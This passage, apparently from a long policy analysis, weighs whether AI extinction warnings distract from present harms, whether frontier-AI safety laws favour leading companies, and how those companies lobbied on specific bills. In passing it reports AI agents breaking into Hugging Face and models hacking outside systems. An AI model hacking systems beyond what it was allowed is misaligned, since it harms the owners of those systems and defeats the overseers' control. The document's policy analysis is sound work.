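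The warnings have also coincided with public hostility to AI. Serazio calls AI "deeply unpopular", and Luccioni and LaCroix cite recent polls in which most Americans oppose building data centres. Several places, including New York State, San Francisco and Thailand, have temporarily halted construction. The warnings may have contributed little to this opposition, since much of it concerns electricity, water and land. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They argue that concern about AI rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, and that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained public action.

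A warning can raise a company's value by making its product look powerful, but it can also lower that value by prompting a restrictive law. Suppose, using invented figures, that a warning makes a company 10 percent more valuable but creates some chance of a law that would destroy 80 percent of that increased value. If the chance is 5 percent, the company comes out about 6 percent ahead on average. If it is 15 percent, the company loses about 3 percent, and the break-even point is a little over 11 percent. None of the market studies provides real figures, because none isolates the effect of a warning on investment or sales. It is plausible that warnings help sell AI, but the size of the effect is unknown, and the overall effect on a company could be negative.

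### The distraction argument, premise by premise

In 2023 an editorial in the scientific journal Nature urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. It said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial. Bristow and colleagues report another complaint, that companies can appear to call for regulation while escaping rules on "lesser" technologies that pose no existential threat. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) lists three consequences of talk about existential risk: money and attention go to governing a machine that does not exist, the dominant firms pose as the only credible guardians of safety, and the public accepts present harms as the price of averting an apocalypse. El Louadi calls these consequences observable but offers no measurements of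 them.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restate the charge as a formal argument:

- **Premise 1:** Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to focus legislation on future AI.
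- **Premise 2:** If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
- **Conclusion:** Talk of existential risk distracts from addressing those harms.

They ask whether each of the four effects exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would take attention away from present harms.

Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that the warnings caused this growth. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rapid development then caused the worry. They add that the money could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. The critics have therefore not proved their case, but the warnings may still have added to the growth that ChatGPT started.

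Swoboda and colleagues agree that executives are prominent in AI policy debates, but note that many people without the executives' financial interests also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. They also point out that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates while playing risks down, so wealth and power are enough to explain executives' influence. This explains why politicians listen to executives, but not what executives gain by talking about extinction. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that an unprecedented threat makes industry insiders look like the only qualified experts, and that decisions about energy and working conditions then seem like engineering problems.

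In their reply about how companies frame the discussion, Swoboda and colleagues rely largely on two cases from 2024. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. Whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues infer that companies care about present harms to their brands and prefer to restrict discussion of harm altogether. But Pichai was responding to a scandal that Google could hardly have ignored. Altman's appearance before Congress in 2023 is better evidence for their view. By Yudkowsky and Soares's account, he raised present concerns and left out extinction, whereas an executive who wanted to distract legislators from present harms would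 have talked about extinction instead.

Swoboda and colleagues have stronger examples on legislation. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. These cases show that politicians could hear a great deal about extinction and still act on present harms, at least until 2024, when the evidence ends.

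Premise 2 assumes that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another. Swoboda and colleagues answer that concern about one danger can spread to others. They report that after the 2023 warnings, Google searches related to AI ethics held steady or grew, and organizations working on the subject continued to receive funding. They allow for some trade-offs, since removing bias from training data, for instance, may help with present harms but do nothing to prevent extinction. They concede that the British government's AI Safety Summit emphasized existential risk, but compare it to climate summits, which put global warming ahead of air pollution.

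They conclude that claims of distraction are "largely unsupported". This is fair to the argument as they state it, but their version is harder to defend than it needs to be. Its first premise asserts four effects together, so it fails if any one is missing, though someone claiming distraction needs to show only one. If legislators neglected discrimination because they were working on extinction risk, that would be distraction, whatever had happened to investment.

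One of the article's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter and campaigns on AI risk. The institute has an interest in showing that such campaigns do no harm. This is a reason to look for cases of distraction that the article might have omitted, though it does not weaken the article's reasoning.

### What alarming headlines do to readers

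Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about existential risks. Others read about immediate harms or about the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would react to the content rather than the tone. Across the experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

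Reading headlines about existential risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If these headlines distracted readers from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after reading about existential risks | Statistically significant after correction? |
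|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Their likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Their likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Their impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Their impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and that many tests will produce some striking results by luck. The fall of 0.42 in May is the only sign of distraction, and it did not recur in the larger experiment in June. Distraction is plausible, since a biased hiring program may seem minor next to the end of humanity, but participants consistently thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

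This is good evidence that an alarming headline does not make ordinary readers stop caring about bias or misinformation, but it is much weaker evidence about legislators and editors. A survey participant can give every danger a high score, but a parliamentary committee has time for only so many hearings and a newspaper has one front page. Legislators may also hear about extinction from lobbyists and advisers for years, whereas the participants read five headlines once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on the risks of treating AI as if it were human, counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but regards the effect of such warnings on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

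In the May experiment, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people how powerful they thought AI was. The published article focuses on distraction, but they have deposited their data, so other researchers could check whether reading about extinction makes AI seem more powerful, which is the first step of the sales mechanism.

### Did lawmakers look away?

As evidence about institutions, Kayser-Bril contrasts the American and European documents of 2016 and 2021, which supposedly ignored societal collapse, with a September 2023 speech by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In the speech, she echoed the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Within months, Kayser-Bril says, von der Leyen was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

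The American part of this comparison is doubtful. The Obama White House's main report on AI in 2016 did mention the possibility of superintelligent machines leaving humans extinct, although it advised that such long-term concerns should have little influence on policy at the time. The European part, if correct, shows that officials added a new risk to the list, but not that they dropped any old ones. To show that, Kayser-Bril would need evidence that officials did less about discrimination or deepfakes than they otherwise would have. The push to weaken the AI Act is the best candidate for such evidence, but politicians can want lighter rules for other reasons, such as the worry about global competition that Newsom gave for his veto.

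Von der Leyen's speech is more suggestive than the lists. In it, she warned of extinction and praised voluntary rules, a combination that suits AI companies very well. A politician who took the risk of extinction seriously would have had more reason to want binding rules. But one speech cannot show that the warning led her to praise voluntary rules, since she might have praised them anyway.

Luccioni and LaCroix describe another way to hide a harm, which is to shift the blame for it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, talk of "rogue" AI made the company's security failures look like unpredictable quirks of the technology. They think people should have judged the incident by the familiar standards of cybersecurity, product safety and corporate responsibility. But the tactic could backfire, because a company that says it cannot control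 its product gives critics a reason to ask why it released or tested the product at all.

Opposition to data centres is hard to reconcile with the claim that warnings of extinction distract people from all of AI's present harms. In 2026, while such warnings filled the news, data centres became an issue in the American midterm elections, and local governments halted construction projects over electricity and water. When xAI, Musk's AI company, powered a data centre with gas turbines, the pollution led to local protests and legal action. If talk of extinction does draw attention away from any harms, they are most likely to be ones that are harder to see. A job applicant turned down by a biased program, for example, may never learn that a program was involved, and depends on journalists, researchers and regulators to find out.

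## Would safety rules protect leading AI companies from rivals?

A safety rule protects the leading AI companies only if it burdens their rivals more than it burdens them. When Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, he assumes that the rules it supports would have this effect. Economists have good reasons to suspect any company that asks for regulation, but AI rules differ in whom they bind, and some burden only the leading companies.

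### Why a company might want regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek regulation and that governments design it mainly to benefit those industries. An industry may want subsidies, fixed prices, barriers to new competitors, or help against substitutes for its product. Butter producers, in his example, would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread. Stigler also noted that the board regulating American airlines had not allowed a single new major airline since 1938.

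Industries tend to win contests over regulation because each company has much more at stake than each member of the public. Suppose a rule costs 100 million households a dollar a year each, and the money goes to ten companies. Each company gains $10 million a year, which is enough to justify hiring a lobbyist, while no household will campaign over a dollar. Stigler admitted exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, so the theory gives a reason to look closely at a rule but doesn't prove that an industry has captured it.

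Such rules often have sincere supporters too, as the economist Bruce Yandle explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists support laws that close liquor stores on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, benefit because they don't have to compete with legal stores that day. A politician can please both groups while citing only the Baptists' reasons. Andreessen uses Yandle's distinction when he divides AI's critics into true believers and opportunists.

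A company can be both "Baptist" and "bootlegger", believing in a rule and profiting from it, so evidence of sincerity does not answer the charge of regulatory capture. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judges from long experience of "corporate BS" that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei "aren't faking it". Even if that is right, Anthropic may profit from the rules they ask for.

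When a safety rule helps large companies against smaller rivals, it usually does so through fixed costs, which are the same for a company of any size. Suppose a rule requires tests and paperwork that cost $5 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue and a 20 percent profit margin earns $2 billion, so the rule takes 0.25 percent of its profit. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and the same margin earns $4 million, so the rule turns its profit into a $1 million loss.

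The large company may even profit from the rule. If two such start-ups close and two-thirds of their customers move to it, it gains about $27 million in sales and $5.3 million in profit, slightly more than the $5 million the rule costs it. Steven Salop and David Scheffman named this strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). The strategy fails if the rule exempts companies with less than, say, $500 million in revenue, because the start-ups then pay nothing and the large company bears its own cost for no gain.

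### What Europe's data law did to small firms

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, applies to firms of nearly every size that handle personal data. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tracked more than 27,000 popular websites' use of outside suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services. In the week after the law took effect, the websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15 percent for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, largely because Google and Facebook gained share.

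The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, although it lasted among advertising suppliers, the group regulators watched most closely. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues, found more damage in a study of 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by half. Much of this evidence comes from comparing the periods before and after the law, so other changes in the store may explain part of the fall.

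These findings support a general suspicion of costly rules. They are less relevant to a law that exempts small companies, because the GDPR has no general exemption of that kind. But in the website study, the websites chose to keep the large suppliers, perhaps because a well-known name seemed legally safer, and an exemption would not prevent that choice. A hospital choosing an AI model might likewise prefer one that government inspectors had tested. An exempt start-up could then lose customers to Anthropic or Google without paying for compliance.

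### Whom the AI laws bind

Most laws on catastrophic risk decide which companies they cover by how much computation was used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Some also consider the company's size. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour would need about 7 million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations, which would cost about $14 million. At the same prices, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million. A well-funded start-up could afford the smaller training run and perhaps the larger one, so a computing threshold alone does not reliably exempt small companies.

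California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, uses both tests. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Only developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The New York legislature originally used spending on computing power as the test in its RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law.

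Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework from June 2026, goes further. It would let the government block dangerous models and would require large developers to hire independent evaluators. It would apply only to companies that had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and had either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet.

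People who want AI to slow down have proposed similar limits. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support a California bill introduced on 8 December 2026, and they advised one of its sponsors. The bill would cap the share of computing power a company may use for advanced AI research and would bar the company, for a set period, from using its newest model to automate that research.

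| Law or proposal | Computing threshold (operations) | Size threshold | Main duties of the companies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety plan, assess catastrophic risks, report incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in revenue | Similar to California's |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ | None | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents, guard against theft |
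| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | 10²⁵ | Over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Publish tests, hire independent evaluators, accept government power to block models |
| California's SB 27 (bill) | 10²⁵ | Over $1 billion in spending on advanced AI research | Cap computing power for research, delay internal use of new models |

The EU AI Act is the exception. A European start-up that trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations would face the same main duties as Google, though the maximum fines are lower for small firms. A firm that adapts someone else's model usually escapes these duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it counts as the model's provider only if its changes take more than a third as much computing power as the original training.

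Another part of the Act more closely resembles the $5 million example. Companies that sell "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, need a quality-management system whatever their size, although the smallest firms may use a simpler one. In a 2021 study for the Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that setting up a quality-management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000. That would be a serious expense for a firm with €2 million in revenue. These rules deal with discrimination and unsafe products, so fear of extinction does not explain them. Europe's rules on present harms give more reason to worry that compliance costs will crush small firms than California's rules on catastrophe do.

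One drawback of thresholds is that a company may stay small to avoid crossing one. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen showed in 2016 that an unusual number of French firms stop growing at 49 employees, just before several labour laws begin to apply. A $500 million revenue threshold should have a weaker effect. A compliance bill of $5 million would be 1 percent of revenue at that point, and few fast-growing companies would turn away customers to avoid it.

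### Rules that would favour the leaders

A licence that every developer needs before it can train or sell a model would protect existing companies best. Newcomers would have to spend money while they waited for permission, and established companies could oppose their applications at licensing hearings. Altman proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023, but only for models above a certain level of capability, and said the rules should not hold back small companies or open-source projects.

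Limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would help leading AI companies even if compliance cost nothing, because these models are a cheap alternative to paying Anthropic or OpenAI. If a rule required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, a company that keeps its model on its own computers could comply easily, while one that has already given copies away could not comply at all. Such a rule also has a real safety reason, since users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and this makes it the hardest kind of rule to judge by who gains.

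A weak law can also serve the leading companies if it replaces a stronger one. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and might even make it harder than before to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of safety by seeking light rules that would spare it. Stigler would recognize this as capture, but Sacks alleges nearly the opposite, that Anthropic wants heavy rules that will hurt start-ups.

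### Sacks against Amodei

Sacks made his charge in October 2025, two weeks after SB 53 became law. Pietsch reported that he called Anthropic "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. Sacks also warned that state laws would form a "patchwork" that slowed the United States in its race with China. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory to back SB 53. The company had also opposed a federal proposal to block state AI laws for ten years.

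The patchwork argument has some force even against laws that exempt start-ups. If fifty states pass AI laws, each with its own definition of a covered company, a start-up must pay lawyers to confirm that it is exempt and to check again as it grows. These legal fees are also a fixed cost, though much smaller than the cost of compliance.

In a statement on 21 October 2025, Amodei pointed to the $500 million threshold in SB 53 and added that Anthropic would be foolish to harm start-ups, because tens of thousands of them are its customers. The threshold is the better answer, because the exemption protects both start-ups that build products on Anthropic's model, Claude, and start-ups that train competing models. Anthropic's interest in its customers gives it a reason to protect only the first group, just as Stigler's butter producer wants more bread but not more margarine.

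Amodei resumed the argument in a post on X in August 2026, as Kahn reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (2026). He wrote that the effect of regulation depends on its contents. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies while *advantaging* smaller competitors", and cited exemptions based on revenue, training costs and a model's capability. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing power, and said that open models only partly solve this because they need it too. He wanted rules that left room for open models while addressing their particular risks.

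In the exchange that followed, Sacks compared an AI regulator to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state office where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. He said that China would not accept the same limits. He also argued that AI is too powerful to centralize. On this view, a rule that left advanced AI with a few companies and the government would create its own danger, even if compliance cost little. Amodei's point about computing power fairly explains why AI is concentrated, but Sacks could accept it and still object to any rule that concentrates it further.

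Kahn sides with Amodei and notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. He concedes that large chains probably find those rules easier to follow, but says the public is still better off with them. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist. It is less useful for predicting the effect on AI, where so few companies can afford to compete at the frontier that losing even one would matter.

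### The November 2026 plan

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

- **Risk assessment:** A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
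- **Testing:** Government agencies or organizations they license would test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, and also its training or internal use.
- **Embedded evaluators:** Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement:** A company might have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build later ones.
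- **Pacing:** The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The wait could last 60 to 90 days, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture, saying that its measures were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. But Amodei's measures apply to frontier models and frontier companies, and under the thresholds in Anthropic's June framework, a firm that adapts a model for its own accounts department would have no obligations. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that users can download and alter. If legislators responded by removing the thresholds, Sacks's objection would become much stronger.

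The plan also differs from the draft that Hashim criticized. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Under the plan, following the law would not protect a company from lawsuits. Both positions are costly for a large company, which would usually prefer one national rule and a shield against liability.

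But Anthropic also competes with OpenAI and Google, which are well above any of these thresholds. A rule that Anthropic already follows can hurt them more than it hurts Anthropic. Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators before Amodei published the plan, and had adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period. A law requiring these measures would force competitors to catch up. The advantage is probably small, since a company of Google's size can easily pay for evaluators and a 60-day wait would be new for Anthropic too. A sincere company would also tend to propose rules that match its own practice, so the match is weak evidence of motive.

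Proposals to slow AI development raise a more serious suspicion. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year competing and each win half the customers. If both halved their spending, each would save $5 billion a year and keep its customers, but if only one did, it would fall behind. Both would therefore gain from a law that made them slow down together. American cigarette makers were in a similar position in 1969, when they offered to stop advertising on radio and television if Congress protected them from antitrust law.

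In the Washington Examiner, Doescher (2026), *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, makes the related claim that Anthropic cannot afford to lose AI's "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps accelerating. As of August, that revenue was growing quickly: Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that it had reached an annualized $65 billion, up from $47 billion in May. A company growing that fast has less need of a truce with its rivals than one struggling to pay to keep up.

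In the Newsweek passage that Stanton quotes, Amodei argued that a law was necessary because "the defection of one company" could put the public at risk. A cartel organizer would ask for a law for fear of defection, and so would anyone who honestly thought the race was dangerous, because one reckless company could cause the disaster that the others had slowed down to avoid. The two explanations differ over companies below the thresholds, which could use the pause to catch up. A cartel would want the law to bind those companies too, but the June framework does not cover them.

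### Where the charge fits

The charge of regulatory capture fits broad licensing, bans on open models, and any costly rule without a size threshold. It fits SB 53 and the RAISE Act poorly because their heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The charge partly fits Amodei's November plan. The plan's testing and evaluators would mainly burden large companies, including Anthropic, but its pacing could save those companies money by reducing competition between them.

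Critics have raised this objection less often against the parts of the plan that most plainly hinder rivals. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China, and Stanton reports that Amodei would block Chinese access to data centres abroad and crack down on distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Chinese laboratories compete with Anthropic, often by giving their models away, and these measures would slow them while doing little harm to Anthropic. Amodei argues that democracies should not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Whether he is right depends on facts about China and military power, not on whether Anthropic benefits.

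A rule shaped by an industry can still address a real danger. In *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that large American meatpackers welcomed federal inspection in 1906 because it would reassure foreign buyers and burden their smaller competitors. They fought mainly over the terms, getting taxpayers to pay for the inspectors and keeping dates off the cans. Government investigators had confirmed that the packing houses were filthy, so inspection was still a sensible response. The packers' influence was a reason to change who paid for it and what the labels had to show.

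Legislators can treat AI proposals the same way, by accepting a requirement and rewriting its terms. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks that AI needs rules but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not devise them. The choice of testers matters especially, because testers who depend on AI companies for fees or future jobs may go easy on them even under a well-designed law. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the country needs "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies". A legislature could adopt Amodei's testing requirement, set the thresholds itself and pay the testers with public funds.

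## How have AI companies acted when binding rules were proposed?

If AI companies warned of catastrophe to obtain rules that protect them, the companies that warn should support binding laws and the others should oppose them. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, while Meta's leaders have mostly played down the danger. Yet when binding laws were proposed, OpenAI and Google usually sided with Meta, and Anthropic usually differed from all three.

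Support for a bill does not show whether a company's warnings are sincere, because a company that feared catastrophe and one that wanted protection from competitors would both want binding laws. Opposition is more informative because it counts against both motives, unless the company had a good objection to that particular bill. The changes a company requests also help to identify its motives. A company seeking protection would want licences, duties that are costly for small developers, and an agency it could hope to influence. A company that warned only to look responsible would praise regulation in general, oppose specific bills and prefer voluntary promises.

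### OpenAI in Brussels

In September 2022, OpenAI sent European officials a white paper on the draft AI Act. Some lawmakers wanted to classify general-purpose models, which customers can put to many uses, as "high-risk", the category with the heaviest duties. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself, although customers might use it in high-risk ways. Time magazine obtained the white paper and reported on it in June 2023, after Altman had spent weeks calling for AI regulation in several capitals. The European Parliament's draft of that month did not classify general-purpose models as high-risk and gave their makers a shorter list of duties.

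Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same result, so OpenAI's influence is hard to measure. But OpenAI sought lighter rules by saying that its product was less dangerous than officials feared, which is the reverse of the argument critics describe. The change also moved duties from the few companies that build large models to the many, often smaller, firms that apply them. Leading companies did therefore lobby at the expense of smaller ones, but they did not rely on warnings of extinction to do so.

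On 24 May 2023, Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. He withdrew the threat within days, shortly before the extinction statement appeared with his signature.

Two years later the companies did divide roughly as the theory predicts. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers could sign to show they were meeting the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, and Meta refused. But the Act was already law, so signing mainly made compliance simpler.

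### The fight over SB 1047

California's SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, was the first serious attempt in the United States to impose binding rules against AI catastrophe. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and let the state sue developers who failed to take reasonable care. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that such rules should come from Congress. Meta objected that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

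Some people who had warned of catastrophe supported the bill. Musk said that California should probably pass it, although it would have covered his company xAI. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, asked Newsom to sign it. A company's lobbying therefore doesn't reliably show what its researchers believe.

In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted them to drop a planned state agency for frontier models, and to let the attorney general sue over poor precautions only if a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. It argued that the science of AI safety was too new for officials to prescribe methods, and that companies should be free to choose their precautions and be held accountable for the results. Legislators made many of the changes. Amodei then told Newsom that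 the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he added that Anthropic was not certain.

These amendments fit poorly with the charge of regulatory capture. Stigler's theory suggests that an industry should want an agency because it can influence the officials who run it, yet Anthropic asked legislators to remove one. The amendments also fit poorly with the view that fear of catastrophe alone guided the company, since a lawsuit after a catastrophe is too late for the victims. Anthropic's stated reasons may have been honest, but the changes also reduced its legal risk.

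SB 1047 is an imperfect test of whether the other companies wanted regulation to protect them from competitors. It exempted cheaper models, so it would have done little to protect OpenAI from start-ups. A company that wanted such protection had no reason to support it. Licensing is a better test. Two years after Altman proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate, he told senators that requiring government approval before companies release powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead. He might have dropped the idea for strategic reasons, because the Trump administration was hostile to it, but OpenAI can hardly have been pursuing protective licences the whole time.

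### Lighter laws and the attempt to block them

After the veto, Wiener wrote SB 53, a lighter bill that dropped most of the earlier bill's liability provisions. Anthropic was the only major company to back it. OpenAI did not say it could "live with" the bill until after it passed, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic's Jack Clark compared the law's requirements to food and medicine labels, and said that the company would have preferred a federal standard but that Congress moved too slowly.

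Anthropic gave up little by supporting SB 53, since it said in its endorsement that the law would formalize practices that it and many competitors already followed. But if the duties were so light, OpenAI, Google and Meta could also have supported the law without giving up much, and they chose not to.

Sacks blamed Anthropic for the wave of state regulation, but New York's RAISE Act fits his account of the company less well. When the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, Anthropic had taken no official position, and Clark complained that the bill's definitions were unclear and that its fines could endanger smaller companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both expressed support only in December, after Governor Hochul's amendments. Anthropic had also asked for a weaker SB 1047.

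The larger companies meanwhile tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI bills in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, and Google also asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. In May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep the block. Amodei opposed it as "too blunt", Quartz reported in *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

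The House bill would have blocked state laws without adding federal safety rules to replace them. Support for it is therefore strong evidence that a company wanted fewer binding rules, at least for the time being. Support for a single national rule would be weaker evidence, because that rule could be strict, and fifty different laws would be a nuisance even for a company that wanted strict ones.

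| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Sought amendments, then gave qualified support | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| Federal block on state AI laws (2025) | Opposed | Had asked for relief from state laws | Lobbied for it | Lobbied for it |
| European code of practice (2025) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused |
| SB 53 (2025) | Supported | Accepted it after it passed | No public support | No public support |
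| White House accord (2026, voluntary) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |

### The White House accord

The companies agreed much more readily to rules that nobody could enforce. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. On 3 December, according to Reuters, the White House said that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

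Companies that warn of catastrophe and companies that don't all signed the accord, so we can't infer the purpose of the warnings from the signatures. Reactions to the accord are better evidence. Amodei called it only "a start" and published his plan for a federal law two months later. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu takes to mean Sacks thought the job was done.

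The accord could still prevent stricter rules, whatever Amodei wants. A legislator who is reluctant to regulate can now say that the companies have outside auditors. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began to hack outside systems. A promise of self-policing is least useful in a case like that, where executives decide whether to heed warnings from their own staff. But the accord also mentions future "laws or regulations", so Congress could treat it as a first draft of legislation.

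### What the companies spent on the 2026 elections

Campaign spending also indicates what AI companies and their leaders want from lawmakers. Much of it goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and related nonprofits before the midterm elections. The center wants stricter limits on such spending, and its total combines donors with opposing aims.

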